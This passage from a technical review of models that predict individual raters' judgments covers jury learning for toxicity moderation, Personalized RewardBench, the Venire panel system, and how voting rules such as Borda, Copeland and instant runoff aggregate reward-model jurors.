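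Some of that last improvement may have little to do with demographics. The models gave a yes-or-no answer for each rater, and without profiles there was little to make those answers differ for the same text. Almost any variation between profiles would move the predicted average away from 0 or 1, which tends to lower squared error. Shuffling the profiles between raters would show how much of the improvement depends on matching each rater with their own profile.

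An average improvement can also hide losses for some groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models by prompting them to rate texts with and without a demographic profile, then comparing the predicted distribution of ratings with that of real raters from the same group. Without a profile, the models matched white, college-educated raters best. Averaged over all groups, profiles made little difference to instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. But the profiles moved predictions closer to the judgments of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, and it was worse when a profile combined two attributes, such as race and gender. A developer who tested only the average would miss this, and might use profiles to represent minority groups even though they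 make predictions for those groups worse.

Fleisig and colleagues also reported errors by group. The error was below 0.66 for conservative and nonbinary raters, among others, and above 1.24 for liberal, politically independent and transgender raters. Liberals and independents are large groups in the United States, so these figures are hard to reconcile with an overall error of 0.69. The discrepancy would be easier to resolve if they had reported the number of raters in each group.

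### Raters who disagree with the rest

Per-rater models are most useful for people whose views differ from the majority's. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models predict those people's judgments as well as everyone else's. The study ran 15 algorithms, including the multi-task model, methods from recommender systems and simple averages, on 46 English datasets covering subjects such as hate speech, humour, emotion and social norms.

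For each text, they calculated the share of other raters who gave a different label from the person in question. If three of four others disagreed, that text counts as 0.75. A rater's disagreement score is the average over all the texts that he or she shares with someone else. The researchers then fitted the following regression:

$$Y_{mda} = \alpha_{md} + \beta_D Z^D_{da} + \beta_S Z^S_{da} + \gamma Z^C_{da} + \varepsilon_{mda}$$

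$Y_{mda}$ is the squared error of algorithm $m$ for rater $a$ in dataset $d$, divided by the square of the rating scale's range. The term $\alpha_{md}$ accounts for how well each algorithm does on each dataset overall, so raters are compared within the same dataset. $Z^D$ is the disagreement score and $Z^S$ is the share of texts the rater didn't judge, both measured in standard deviations. $Z^C$ corrects for how many of the rater's judgments were in the test, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error.

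The coefficient for disagreement was 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). A five-point scale has a range of 4, so one more standard deviation of disagreement adds $0.025 \times 4^2 = 0.4$ to the squared error. If a typical rater's squared error is 1.0, a rater one standard deviation higher in disagreement has a squared error of 1.4, which raises the typical miss from 1 point to about 1.2. The relationship held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

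Some increase is expected, because an algorithm that leans towards the average makes larger errors for people far from it. A per-rater model should correct for this, but these algorithms evidently do so only in part. However, the disagreement score counts careless raters as well as sincere dissenters, and the researchers had no repeated judgments to separate the two. The coefficient is therefore an upper estimate of how badly the algorithms predict sincere dissenters' judgments.

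Lowmanstone and colleagues found that having judged fewer texts had no detectable effect on total error (coefficient 0.001, interval −0.001 to 0.003). Sarumi and colleagues found that per-rater modelling helps more when each rater has given more labels, but they measured the gain over a model with no information about the rater. Total error can be low even for a rater with only ten judgments, because a rater with ordinary views is easy to predict from everyone else's judgments. Lowmanstone and colleagues' regression also gives more weight to raters with more test judgments, so people with very few judgments hardly affect the result.

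Neither result extends to new cases or new people. Lowmanstone and colleagues hid a random 5% of the judgments but kept at least one for every text and every rater in training, so they tested only predictions for texts and raters the model had already seen. The study is also correlational. The researchers suggest that people who withhold data are unlikely to get much worse predictions, but they didn't remove anyone's data to check, and prolific raters may differ from occasional ones in more than how much they rated.

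### A benchmark for personalised reward models

The tests so far use labels and scores, whereas *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses choices between chatbot answers. It contains 2,830 questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, or society and culture, each asked by a different person. An existing dataset lists what each person wanted the answer to cover, usually about five points. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed those points and another that deliberately avoided them. A reward model is correct when it scores the first answer higher.

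Five human annotators checked that the answers differed mainly in how well they covered the person's points. On this measure, the preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5, and the rejected ones about 1.5. General quality was high for both, though the preferred answers averaged about 4.9 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
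| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model, Llama 3.2 3B | 69.0 | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| GPO, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8 | 66.5 | 67.6 |
| VPL, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| PAL, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the person's points | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

The last row shows that the task is easy when a model is given what the person wants. The other models in the table received no information about the person, so they could do better than chance only by predicting what most people want. Writing style also reveals part of the answer. A classifier that used only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" was right 61–65% of the time, so about 65% is a fairer baseline than 50%. Gemini may also lead partly because it wrote both answers.

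The personalised methods scored lower than the pooled model when it used the smaller Llama. But the benchmark has only one question per person and no record of the person's earlier choices, which VPL and PAL need, so Ma and colleagues adapted them to use a description based on up to ten of the person's earlier posts. The benchmark is therefore closest to a rater split with attributes only, with posts in place of demographics. Adding the raw posts to the input of general reward models lowered their accuracy. Training another model to turn the posts into a list of likely wishes reversed this drop and often gave better results than using no posts.

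A reward model is useful if it leads to better answers, so Ma and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predicted answer quality. They used each of six general reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small chatbot. They also trained the chatbot with each reward model separately. Another language model then graded the answers against each person's list of points. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these grades was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. Two earlier benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

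The evidence is too weak to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will perform in use. They tested six reward models, and with so few, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, about 54%, came second in both practical tests. The benchmark did identify the best of the six, but that is only one correct pick. Two of the six made the chatbot worse when used to train it.

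*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a similar result for human ratings. Learned reward models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers, roughly the same as the stronger general-purpose language models. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and the paper suggests that the person the chatbot wrote the answer for should ideally judge it.

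### New topics and moral questions

A rater's scores on one topic may not predict their scores on another. Suppose a rater scores swearing 1 point below the panel average but insults to religion 1 point above it. A model trained on comments full of swearing would learn that this rater is lenient, and its predictions for religious insults would be 2 points too low. An ordinary case split wouldn't reveal this error, because both kinds of comment would appear in training.

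A developer can test for this by grouping cases into topics, leaving one topic out of training at a time, and comparing the error on that topic with the error from an ordinary case split. Both versions should train on the same number of judgments, because otherwise the model might do worse on the left-out topic just from having less data.

Tests like this are very rare. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes one in which a language model drafted statements meant to win broad agreement among people with different opinions. The researchers held out whole groups of related questions. On the new topics, people preferred the model's average statement to the average human opinion 76% of the time, about as often as on familiar topics. This measures how popular the statements were and doesn't show that a model can predict what each person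 would think about a new topic. Wang and colleagues got similar results on offensiveness with datasets absent from training, but those datasets differed in source as well as topic.

Tests with moral judgments are also scarce. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) covers people's verdicts on social situations and distinguishes two ways of dividing them into training and test sets. A verdict split assigns verdicts at random, so the same situation can appear in both sets, as in gap-filling. A situation split keeps the test situations out of training, and earlier work found it the hardest split. A developer who saw only verdict-split results would probably overestimate how well a model predicts verdicts on new moral questions.

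Other evidence covers only parts of the problem. The kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues used known participants and a single dilemma. GPO's tests on contentious survey questions used new groups but questions the model had already seen. PRISM has new raters and contested subjects, but people there chose between chatbot answers rather than judging the moral or political questions themselves. Few tests, if any, have a model predict how a new person would judge a moral or political question on a new topic. Anyone who wants a virtual jury for such questions would have to run that test first.

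### A reporting checklist

A developer who publishes results for a per-rater or group-conditioned model should report:

- **The split.** Say whether the test raters, cases and topics were absent from training, and how many judgments each new rater supplied. For a rater split, say whether the cases were also new.
- **The judgments.** Say what people judged and whether the raters were real or simulated.
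- **The baselines.** Include the most frequent label, a pooled model trained on the same data, and the pooled model adjusted for each rater's strictness. If the model uses demographics, include a version with the attributes shuffled between raters.
- **Contested cases.** Give their results separately, next to the raters' self-agreement on the same cases.
- **Uncertainty about people.** Calculate confidence intervals by resampling raters, since 50 judgments from one person say little about anybody else.
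- **Error by group.** Give the number of raters in each group, and show whether adding demographics helped or hurt each one. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations in this field describe gaps without judging them, so decide before the test how large a gap would be unacceptable.
- **Error for dissenters.** Rank raters by how often they disagree with others in the training data, then give the test error for the most dissenting fifth. Use repeated cases to separate people with stable minority views from careless ones.
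- **Results in use.** If the model will select or train a chatbot's answers, have the people it is supposed to represent rate those answers.

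## Composing a virtual jury: jury learning step by step

A per-rater model that passes these tests can estimate how each panelist would judge a new comment, but a moderator still needs a single decision on whether to remove it. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes that decision with a virtual jury. Someone chooses which raters count and in what proportion, and the system combines their predicted judgments. If women receive most of the abuse on a forum, its operator could give them eight of twelve seats, even if most raters in the data are men.

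Gordon and colleagues tested the method on the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected, on a scale where 0 means not toxic, 1 slightly toxic and 4 extremely toxic. They expect it to work for other tasks on which raters disagree, but all their results concern toxicity.

### Predicting one juror's score

The network combines three kinds of vector:

- **Text.** BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, converts the comment into a list of numbers.
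- **Rater.** Each rater has a list of 32 numbers, which the network learns from that person's ratings.
- **Groups.** Each group a rater belongs to, such as parents or conservatives, also has a list of 32 learned numbers.

Everyone in a group contributes to the group's vector, which helps when a rater has scored only about 20 comments. The rater's own vector captures how that person differs from their groups.

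The network joins these vectors end to end into one list, $x_0$, and passes it through a Deep & Cross Network, a design from recommender systems. Its "cross" layers multiply the inputs together:

$$x_{l+1} = x_0 \odot (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the input to layer $l$, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the model learns $W_l$ and $b_l$ during training. The multiplication lets a rater's effect depend on the text. Suppose one number is high for comments that insult a religion, and another is high for raters who strongly object to such insults. Their product is large only when such a rater reads such a comment. A model that adds the rater's vector to the text's, as AART does, can't represent this if its final layer is linear. Three ordinary layers (the "deep" part) can capture more complicated patterns, and a final layer outputs the score.

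A film recommender can usually draw on other viewers' ratings of the same film, but nobody has rated a new comment. Jury learning therefore has to rely on the comment's text and on how the rater scored similar comments.

Gordon and colleagues first trained BERTweet on a separate toxicity dataset. They then trained the whole network for two passes through the ratings, froze BERTweet, and trained the other parts for eight more. Language models of this kind soon start to memorise their training data, but the rater and group vectors start from random values and need more training.

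### From twelve seats to a verdict

To judge a comment, the system works as follows:

1. The user fills in a "juror sheet" for each of twelve seats. A sheet can specify one attribute, such as Black, or several, such as a Black LGBTQ+ woman. It can also name a particular rater.
2. The system randomly draws a matching rater for each seat.
3. The network predicts the score that each of the twelve would give.
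4. The system averages the twelve scores. If the task has labels instead of scores, it takes a majority vote.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has 100 juries with the same composition but different members.
6. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages.

If $J_j$ is the set of people on jury $j$ and $\hat{s}_i(x)$ is the predicted score of rater $i$ for comment $x$, the verdict is

$$V(x) = \operatorname*{median}_{j = 1, \dots, 100} \left( \frac{1}{12} \sum_{i \in J_j} \hat{s}_i(x) \right).$$

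Twelve is the usual size of an American jury, but any number works if the data include enough raters.

The system also shows how the verdicts of the 100 juries were distributed. If 85 juries find a comment toxic, the overall verdict depends little on which jurors were drawn, but if only 55 do, a different draw could easily reverse it. The distribution measures how much juries differ, but not whether the predictions are right.

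For scores, sampling makes little difference to the verdict, because averaging the predictions for everyone eligible for each seat would usually give nearly the same number. The main benefit of drawing actual raters is that users can inspect them. The interface shows each juror's background, past ratings and typical prediction error, and where the juror falls within their group. This makes it harder to treat one juror as the voice of a whole group, which would be the ecological fallacy.

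### What the median protects against

Taking the median limits the damage from a few badly modelled raters. If the network predicts a 4 for a rater who would give a 0, the average of any jury that includes that rater rises by $4/12 \approx 0.33$. When 60 raters are eligible for six seats, that rater sits on about ten of the 100 juries, and the median barely moves. But when only 12 are eligible, the rater sits on about half the juries, and the median can shift noticeably.

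The median does not protect against an error that affects every juror. If the network misses a sarcastic threat and its predictions are 0.5 too low for all of them, all 100 averages fall by 0.5, and so does the verdict.

### How accurate the jurors were

Gordon and colleagues tested the network on 5,000 new comments with 24,545 ratings. They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual scores. The error was 0.90 for a pooled model, 0.81 for a version of the network with group vectors but no rater vectors, and 0.61 for the full network. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from modelling individual raters.

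| Raters | Pooled model | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The improvement was largest for Black raters, whose scores the pooled model predicted worst. That model's error was 35% higher for them than for Asian raters, while jury learning's was only 5% higher. This accuracy matters because reserving jury seats for Black raters would be of little use if the network predicted their scores badly.

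The comments were new but the raters were known, so this case split doesn't cover people who join the panel later.

Some of the improvement may also come from learning how strict each rater is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a simple adjustment for each rater makes toxicity predictions far more accurate, but they did not include such a model in their comparison.

### How accurate the verdicts were

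The researchers tested verdicts on 550 comments that ten people had rated. They treated those ten as a jury and compared their average predicted score with their average actual score. The error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the pooled model. Jury learning did better even with the original mix of raters, because an average of only ten people depends heavily on who they are.

The error of 0.27 also gives a rough idea of how much of the network's error affects all jurors alike. If the ten errors were independent, averaging would divide the individual error by $\sqrt{10}$, reducing it from 0.61 to 0.19. Writing $\rho$ for the share of the error variance that is common to everyone rating the same comment,

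$$\left(\frac{0.27}{0.61}\right)^2 = \rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{10}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho \approx 0.11.$$

The common part alone would produce an error of about $0.61 \times \sqrt{0.11} \approx 0.20$. Drawing more jurors or juries can't reduce the error below this. The figure is approximate because the calculation assumes that individual scores were as hard to predict on these 550 comments as on the others.

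These juries consisted of whoever happened to rate a comment. Gordon and colleagues did not recruit a jury with a chosen composition, such as eight women and four men, to compare its verdicts with the predicted ones.

### Seats that depend on the case

The best jury for a sexist comment may not be the best for a racist one. Gordon and colleagues therefore allow conditional juries, in which some seats change with the case. In their example, six seats stay the same. The other six go to women if a tweet contains the #MeToo hashtag, and to Black raters if it contains the Black Lives Matter hashtag. A news-sharing site could instead fill four seats according to the section where a comment appears.

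Rules like these work only if the system can identify what a comment is about. An insult aimed at women rarely comes with a hashtag, and an insult aimed at a Black woman could match both rules or neither. Topic modelling, which sorts texts by subject automatically, would catch more cases but would also misclassify some comments.

Fleisig and colleagues also object that the people choosing jurors may not recognise which group a comment targets, or may favour jurors likely to agree with them. Their system uses a language model to predict the targeted group, finds the raters who belong to it, and predicts their ratings. Its error in predicting the targeted group's average rating was 22% lower than that of a model that ignored who the raters were.

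This reduces the influence of a moderator's biases but assumes that the targeted group's opinion matters most. Fleisig and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the group is the most affected and usually has the most relevant experience. They also suggest that moderators could use the prediction as extra information when they choose a jury themselves.

### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

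If a jury finds a comment harmless, a user may want to know what kind of jury would have found it toxic. Gordon and colleagues call this a counterfactual jury. Suppose group $k$ has $p_k$ seats and a predicted score of $s_k$. The system looks for new seat numbers $p_k^*$ that move the average to the other side of the threshold with the smallest total squared change:

$$\min_{p^*} \sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_k p_k^* = 12, \qquad \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k^* s_k > 1.$$

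The seat numbers must be whole and can't be negative.

Suppose three groups have predicted scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5, and hold 6, 4 and 2 seats. The average is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 1.5}{12} = 0.80,$$

which is below the threshold of 1, so the jury finds the comment harmless. The table shows some alternatives.

| Seats | Squared change | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
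| 4, 4, 4 | 8 | 0.97 |
| 3, 5, 4 | 14 | 1.00 |
| 4, 3, 5 | 14 | 1.02 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 18 | 1.05 |

The counterfactual jury is (4, 3, 5), with a squared change of $2^2 + 1^2 + 3^2 = 14$. The jury (3, 5, 4) has the same squared change, but its average is exactly 1 and the formula requires more than 1. In their study with moderators, Gordon and colleagues counted an average of exactly 1 as toxic, and under that rule the two juries would tie.

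Reversing this verdict requires moving at least three seats between groups. Because the search minimizes the sum of squared changes, it takes those seats from two groups rather than all from one, and so selects (4, 3, 5) over (3, 4, 5). Sometimes no counterfactual jury exists. If every group's score were below 1, no allocation of seats would produce a toxic verdict, so people unhappy with the verdict couldn't blame the choice of groups.

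However, this calculation assigns the same score to everyone in a group, while actual jurors within a group vary. If predicted scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.6, about 12% of juries drawn with the original composition would already find the comment toxic, and about 46% of those drawn with the counterfactual composition would still find it harmless. Users therefore need to see the spread of verdicts for both compositions to judge whether three seats decided the case.

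### The juries that moderators chose

To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on the chat platform Discord. Each moderator read sample comments from a fictional social media platform and assigned a jury's twelve seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries and excluded the other two because those moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone" rather than raters who had described themselves that way.

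The researchers compared these juries with the average make-up of the people who rated each comment in the dataset, 74% of whom were White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors, or about nine of the twelve seats, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity, fairness or equal representation. Ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

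The form may have encouraged this. It listed seven options for race, so a moderator who spread the seats evenly across them would have given fewer than two to White jurors. A form that started from the community's make-up might have produced quite different juries.

The researchers then had the virtual juries judge comments from the test data. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the pooled model's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The comments with reversed decisions tended to be more divisive, with two randomly chosen raters disagreeing about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments. Jury learning also predicted the chosen jurors' ratings more accurately than the pooled model, with an error of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

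The 13.6% reflects both the moderators' choice of raters and a change of model. Some decisions would probably have flipped even if the moderators had copied the dataset's mix of raters. Comparing each moderator's jury with one from the same model that had the dataset's proportions would isolate the effect of composition. The figure also depends on the threshold for calling a comment toxic, which was an average score of 1, or "slightly toxic". A platform that removed only clearly toxic comments might see more or fewer flips.

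The study also doesn't show that the new decisions were better. The researchers calculated the verdicts after the survey, so the moderators couldn't see them and revise their juries. The moderators rated the legitimacy of both approaches, but only from descriptions. Nobody asked the members of a real community which outcomes they preferred. A platform could ask members directly by showing them a sample of comments whose decisions flipped, without revealing which system made each decision, and asking which decision was right.

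### Empty seats and biased choices

A dataset can have thousands of raters and still lack enough people for a specific seat. The test data included 9,087 White raters but only 54 who were Hispanic, male and conservative. When a group has too few raters, the interface blocks it and shows a message advising the user to collect more data. In the moderator study, Gordon and colleagues dropped about 4% of juror sheets because too few people in the data had the requested combination of attributes.

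Even when every seat is filled, the jurors come only from the people who rated comments for the dataset. If eight seats are reserved for women, the eight women who fill them may differ from the women who use a particular forum. Readers can't see this difference in the jury's published composition. A platform could reduce it by asking its own members to rate comments and drawing jurors from them.

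Gordon and colleagues also acknowledge that a user who selects racist jurors, deliberately or by accident, will get a racist classifier. They say jury learning is meant to make the decision process more just but can't guarantee fair outcomes. In their view, openly choosing the right people is often better than training on an arbitrary set of raters and correcting the results afterwards.

Their main safeguard is transparency. They propose that platforms publish the composition of their juries and offer a public version of the tool where anyone can try alternatives. People affected could then object to a composition, much as lawyers in the United States can object when jurors are removed on improper grounds. But such objections would achieve little unless someone could make the platform change its jury.

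### Jurors who all vote the same way

Choosing the jurors has no effect if the model predicts nearly the same judgment for everyone. *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in a similar network tested on argument quality. Five raters judged how concrete an argument was, whether its conclusion followed from its premise, and whether the conclusion was new. The scores are average F1 per rater, on a scale from 0 to 100.

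| Model | Concrete | Valid | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label for everyone | 53.8 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| Separate output heads | 50.8 | 53.8 | 47.0 |
| Network like jury learning's | 57.8 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| The same, with a text encoder for each rater | 57.8 | 62.1 | 57.0 |

The network similar to jury learning's had the best average on all three tasks, but it predicted almost no disagreement. In the concreteness data, two raters thought a German text meaning "bike lane blocked by cars" was highly concrete, two moderately concrete and one not very concrete. The network predicted "moderately concrete" for all five, while the version with separate text encoders got four of the five right. But that version needs a language model for every rater, which would be impractical with 17,280 people.

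The toxicity results suggest that the original jury learning network distinguishes between raters, since otherwise its error would be close to the pooled model's. A developer should still check that jurors' predicted scores for the same comment vary about as much as real raters' scores do. If they vary too little, the verdict will look more certain than it is, and changing the jury's composition will affect the verdict less than it should.

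### Deliberation and responsibility

Jury learning borrows the idea of selecting a group to reach a verdict by voting, but its jurors never talk to one another. Suppose a comment contains a slur that only one juror recognises. That juror rates it 4 and the other eleven each rate it 0.5, so the average is 0.79 and the comment stays up. On a real jury, the first juror could explain the slur and the others might change their minds. But discussion can also push a group towards more extreme views. Gordon and colleagues say they never intended the comparison with legal juries to be complete.

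In a US court, both sides argue over who should serve on the jury, whereas a single moderator can compose a virtual jury. Gordon and colleagues suggest involving the community, and describe a hypothetical site where members test different compositions and agree on one.

A platform could also avoid blame by claiming that the jurors, rather than the company, decided to remove a post. But the company chooses who composes the jury, which comments it judges, and whether its verdict can overrule a moderator. Gordon and colleagues recognise this risk and answer that the organisation using a classifier remains responsible for its decisions, but nothing in the method enforces this.

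### Attempts to match or rebuild the network

Later work on the same toxicity ratings gives mixed support for the original accuracy figures. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) joined a learned vector for each rater to a vector for the text, which resembles part of jury learning's design. The error was about 0.80, barely below their baseline's 0.81.

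They had more success with a simpler design. It combines the comment with the rater's demographics, survey answers and earlier ratings in one passage, converts the passage into numbers with an OpenAI model, and predicts the score with a small network. Its error was 0.61, the same as jury learning's. With only the comment as input, its error was 0.75, much lower than the 0.90 of Gordon and colleagues' pooled model. The two studies may have used different test comments, but the result suggests that some of jury learning's original advantage was due to a weak text model. Information about the rater reduced the error by 0.14 in the later study, compared with 0.29 in the original.

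*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reconstructs jury learning with a newer text model and tests it on five datasets covering toxicity, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and how well doctors communicate. The reconstruction was often among the second-best methods at predicting individual ratings, but it did much worse on toxicity, the task for which Gordon and colleagues had designed jury learning.

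A likely reason is that only 40% of the raters in the toxicity test had appeared in training, compared with 85–92% of those in the other four datasets. Gordon and colleagues had tested raters who had appeared in training. The reconstruction gave every new rater the same default vector, so the network could distinguish new raters only by their demographics. The two studies may also have identified raters differently, since Fleisig and colleagues found no rater codes in their copy of the data. A developer who expects to add jurors later should therefore collect some ratings from each new juror and fit their vector before including them in a jury.

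### Jurors written as personas

A virtual jury can also consist of invented people. *CyberJurors* (2026) describes simulated jurors for disputes between buyers and sellers on a second-hand shopping site. Each juror is a language model prompted with a name, age, gender, occupation, personality and interests. The prompt also suggests that a professional might focus on the details of a contract, while an ordinary consumer might care more about fairness.

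Such jurors need no rating data, so any seat can be filled. But their differences come from the prompt and from what the language model associates with each description, rather than from anyone's past judgments. If a user disputes a juror's vote in jury learning, the operator can compare it with that rater's actual judgments of similar comments, which isn't possible with an invented juror.

### Plans for deployment

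In October 2022, The Stanford Daily reported in *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* that the researchers hoped to deploy jury learning soon on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) suggests uses beyond toxicity, such as a misinformation jury that might reserve seats by education, media habits or fact-checking experience. Gordon (2023), in *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement*, combined jury learning with a way to measure how much standard tests overstate a model's performance when raters disagree. None of these accounts describes a platform using the method for live decisions.

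### Using predicted votes to call a human panel

Volunteer moderators on Reddit usually rule on posts alone, and two earlier audits found that moderators of the same community disagreed on 16–23% of cases. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) predicts how each moderator would rule and uses those predictions to recommend a panel of human moderators for cases likely to divide the team.

The researchers simulated this with the toxicity ratings. One randomly chosen rater made the initial decision, and the system predicted the votes of 100 others. If the system sent the comment to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. The most effective rule prioritized comments where the initial decision conflicted most with the predicted votes. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels matched the majority of the five actual raters about as often as sending every comment did.

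Prioritizing comments with the most evenly split predictions revealed more disagreements than choosing comments at random, but it didn't make decisions more consistent. When opinion is nearly evenly split, additional votes are almost as likely to favour the minority as the majority.

The saving was smaller in a more realistic test, in which 34 paid participants applied a real Reddit community's rule against rudeness. The system had to send about 60% of comments to panels to get close to the consistency of sending them all. The training set was smaller and, as in real moderation records, few of its comments had decisions from several people.

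In interviews before the researchers built Venire, moderators welcomed a way to find disagreements they would otherwise miss, and some thought it would help train newcomers. They also worried about extra work and delays, since a post may no longer matter by the time a panel has voted. Moderators later tried the system on real cases from a community they didn't moderate and found its recommendations useful for deciding when to ask for a panel. As with jury learning, this test took place outside normal moderation, so it doesn't show how often a busy team would follow the recommendations.

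## Choosing the voting rule and using the jury's verdict

Jury learning averages its jurors' toxicity scores, which makes sense because all the raters used the same five-point scale. Jurors that judge chatbot answers are usually reward models fitted to comparisons, and their rewards have no common scale. A developer must either put the rewards on one scale before averaging them or use only each juror's ranking of the answers.

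### Averaging the jurors' rewards

Suppose twelve jurors rank three answers as follows.

| Jurors | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | C | B | A |
| 3 | B | C | A |

If every juror's model assigns rewards of 2, 1 and 0, B has the highest total, with 15 to C's 11 and A's 10. But Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that doubling one person's rewards can change the result without changing that person's preferences. If one of the five jurors who favour A has rewards $k$ times as large as everyone else's, A's total is $8 + 2k$ and B's is $14 + k$, so A wins once $k$ exceeds 6.

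Differences that large are plausible because reward gaps grow with a rater's consistency. The gap for a rater who picks the same answer 99.8% of the time is about six times the gap for one who picks it 73% of the time.

The average is even harder to find if the developer has removed the raters' names. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that no method can reliably recover the average reward of even two people from pooled comparisons, however many there are. For example, if two people's reward gaps between A and B are 20 and −5, the average favours A by 7.5, but A wins only 50.3% of the pooled comparisons. If the gaps are 5 and −20, the average favours B by 7.5, but A still wins 49.7%.

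A developer who knows which rater made each judgment can put the jurors on a common scale before averaging, but has to choose how. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's priorities as a vector of weights, scales every vector to the same length, and averages them. It notes that averaging requires a common normalisation and that other choices are possible. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two considerations and another cares about both equally. If the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, the averaged weights make the second consideration count 41% as much as the first. If the weights themselves add up to 1, it counts 33% as much.

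Another option is to collect judgments that fix the scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a pooled model that predicts an average reward and a spread for each response. Comparisons alone don't determine the scale of these two numbers, but adding two labels per response, for whether it clears a low and a high quality threshold, does. The paper takes these labels from existing reward models and AI judges. A developer could instead ask each juror to mark some answers as bad, acceptable or good, but this would make jurors comparable only if they all meant the same thing by "good".

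Voting on rankings avoids these choices, since multiplying a juror's rewards by a positive number doesn't change the order of the answers. But rankings leave out how strongly each juror feels, so seven jurors who slightly prefer one answer will outvote five who find it degrading.

### Four voting rules and three winners

The same twelve rankings produce different winners under different rules.

| Rule | How it works | Count | Winner |
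|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The answer with the most first places wins | A 5, C 4, B 3 | A |
| Instant runoff | Remove the answer with the fewest first places, pass its votes to those jurors' next choice, and repeat | B goes out, then C beats A by 7 to 5 | C |
| Copeland | An answer gets a point for each rival that a majority ranks below it | B 2, C 1, A 0 | B |
| Borda | An answer gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place | B 15, C 11, A 10 | B |

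Plurality elects A although seven of the twelve jurors rank it last. B beats A by 7 to 5 and C by 8 to 4, so it is the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every rival head to head. Copeland's rule always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Instant runoff eliminates B in the first round because only three jurors rank it first.

Whether B should win depends on what the jury is for. If the aim is an answer that nobody strongly rejects, B is the obvious choice because no juror ranks it last. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a formal test for this aim, the proportional veto core, which lets any share of the voters veto about the same share of the options. Seven jurors rank A last and five rank C last. Both groups are larger than a third of the jury, so each can veto one of the three answers, leaving only B.

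### Near-duplicate answers

A chatbot that generates ten candidate answers may produce four versions of one idea. Two answers are clones if every juror ranks them next to each other. A voting rule satisfies independence of clones if adding a clone of an existing answer doesn't change which idea wins.

Plurality fails this test. If A gains a duplicate and A's five supporters split 3 to 2 between the two versions, C wins with four first-place votes. Under instant runoff, the weaker version of A goes out first and its votes pass to the other version, so C wins as before.

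Duplicates can also help an idea. Suppose the chatbot adds two slightly worse versions of C, which every juror ranks just below the original. With five answers, a first place is worth 4 Borda points, a second place 3, and so on. C now scores 35 and B scores 31, so C wins. Each duplicate gives C another point on every ballot, but gives B one only on ballots that rank B above C.

Copeland's result doesn't change in these examples, but it can when majorities form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three are tied with one win each. Adding a duplicate of C then gives B a second win and leaves A with one. The Schulze rule, which compares chains of head-to-head victories, always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one and is also independent of clones.

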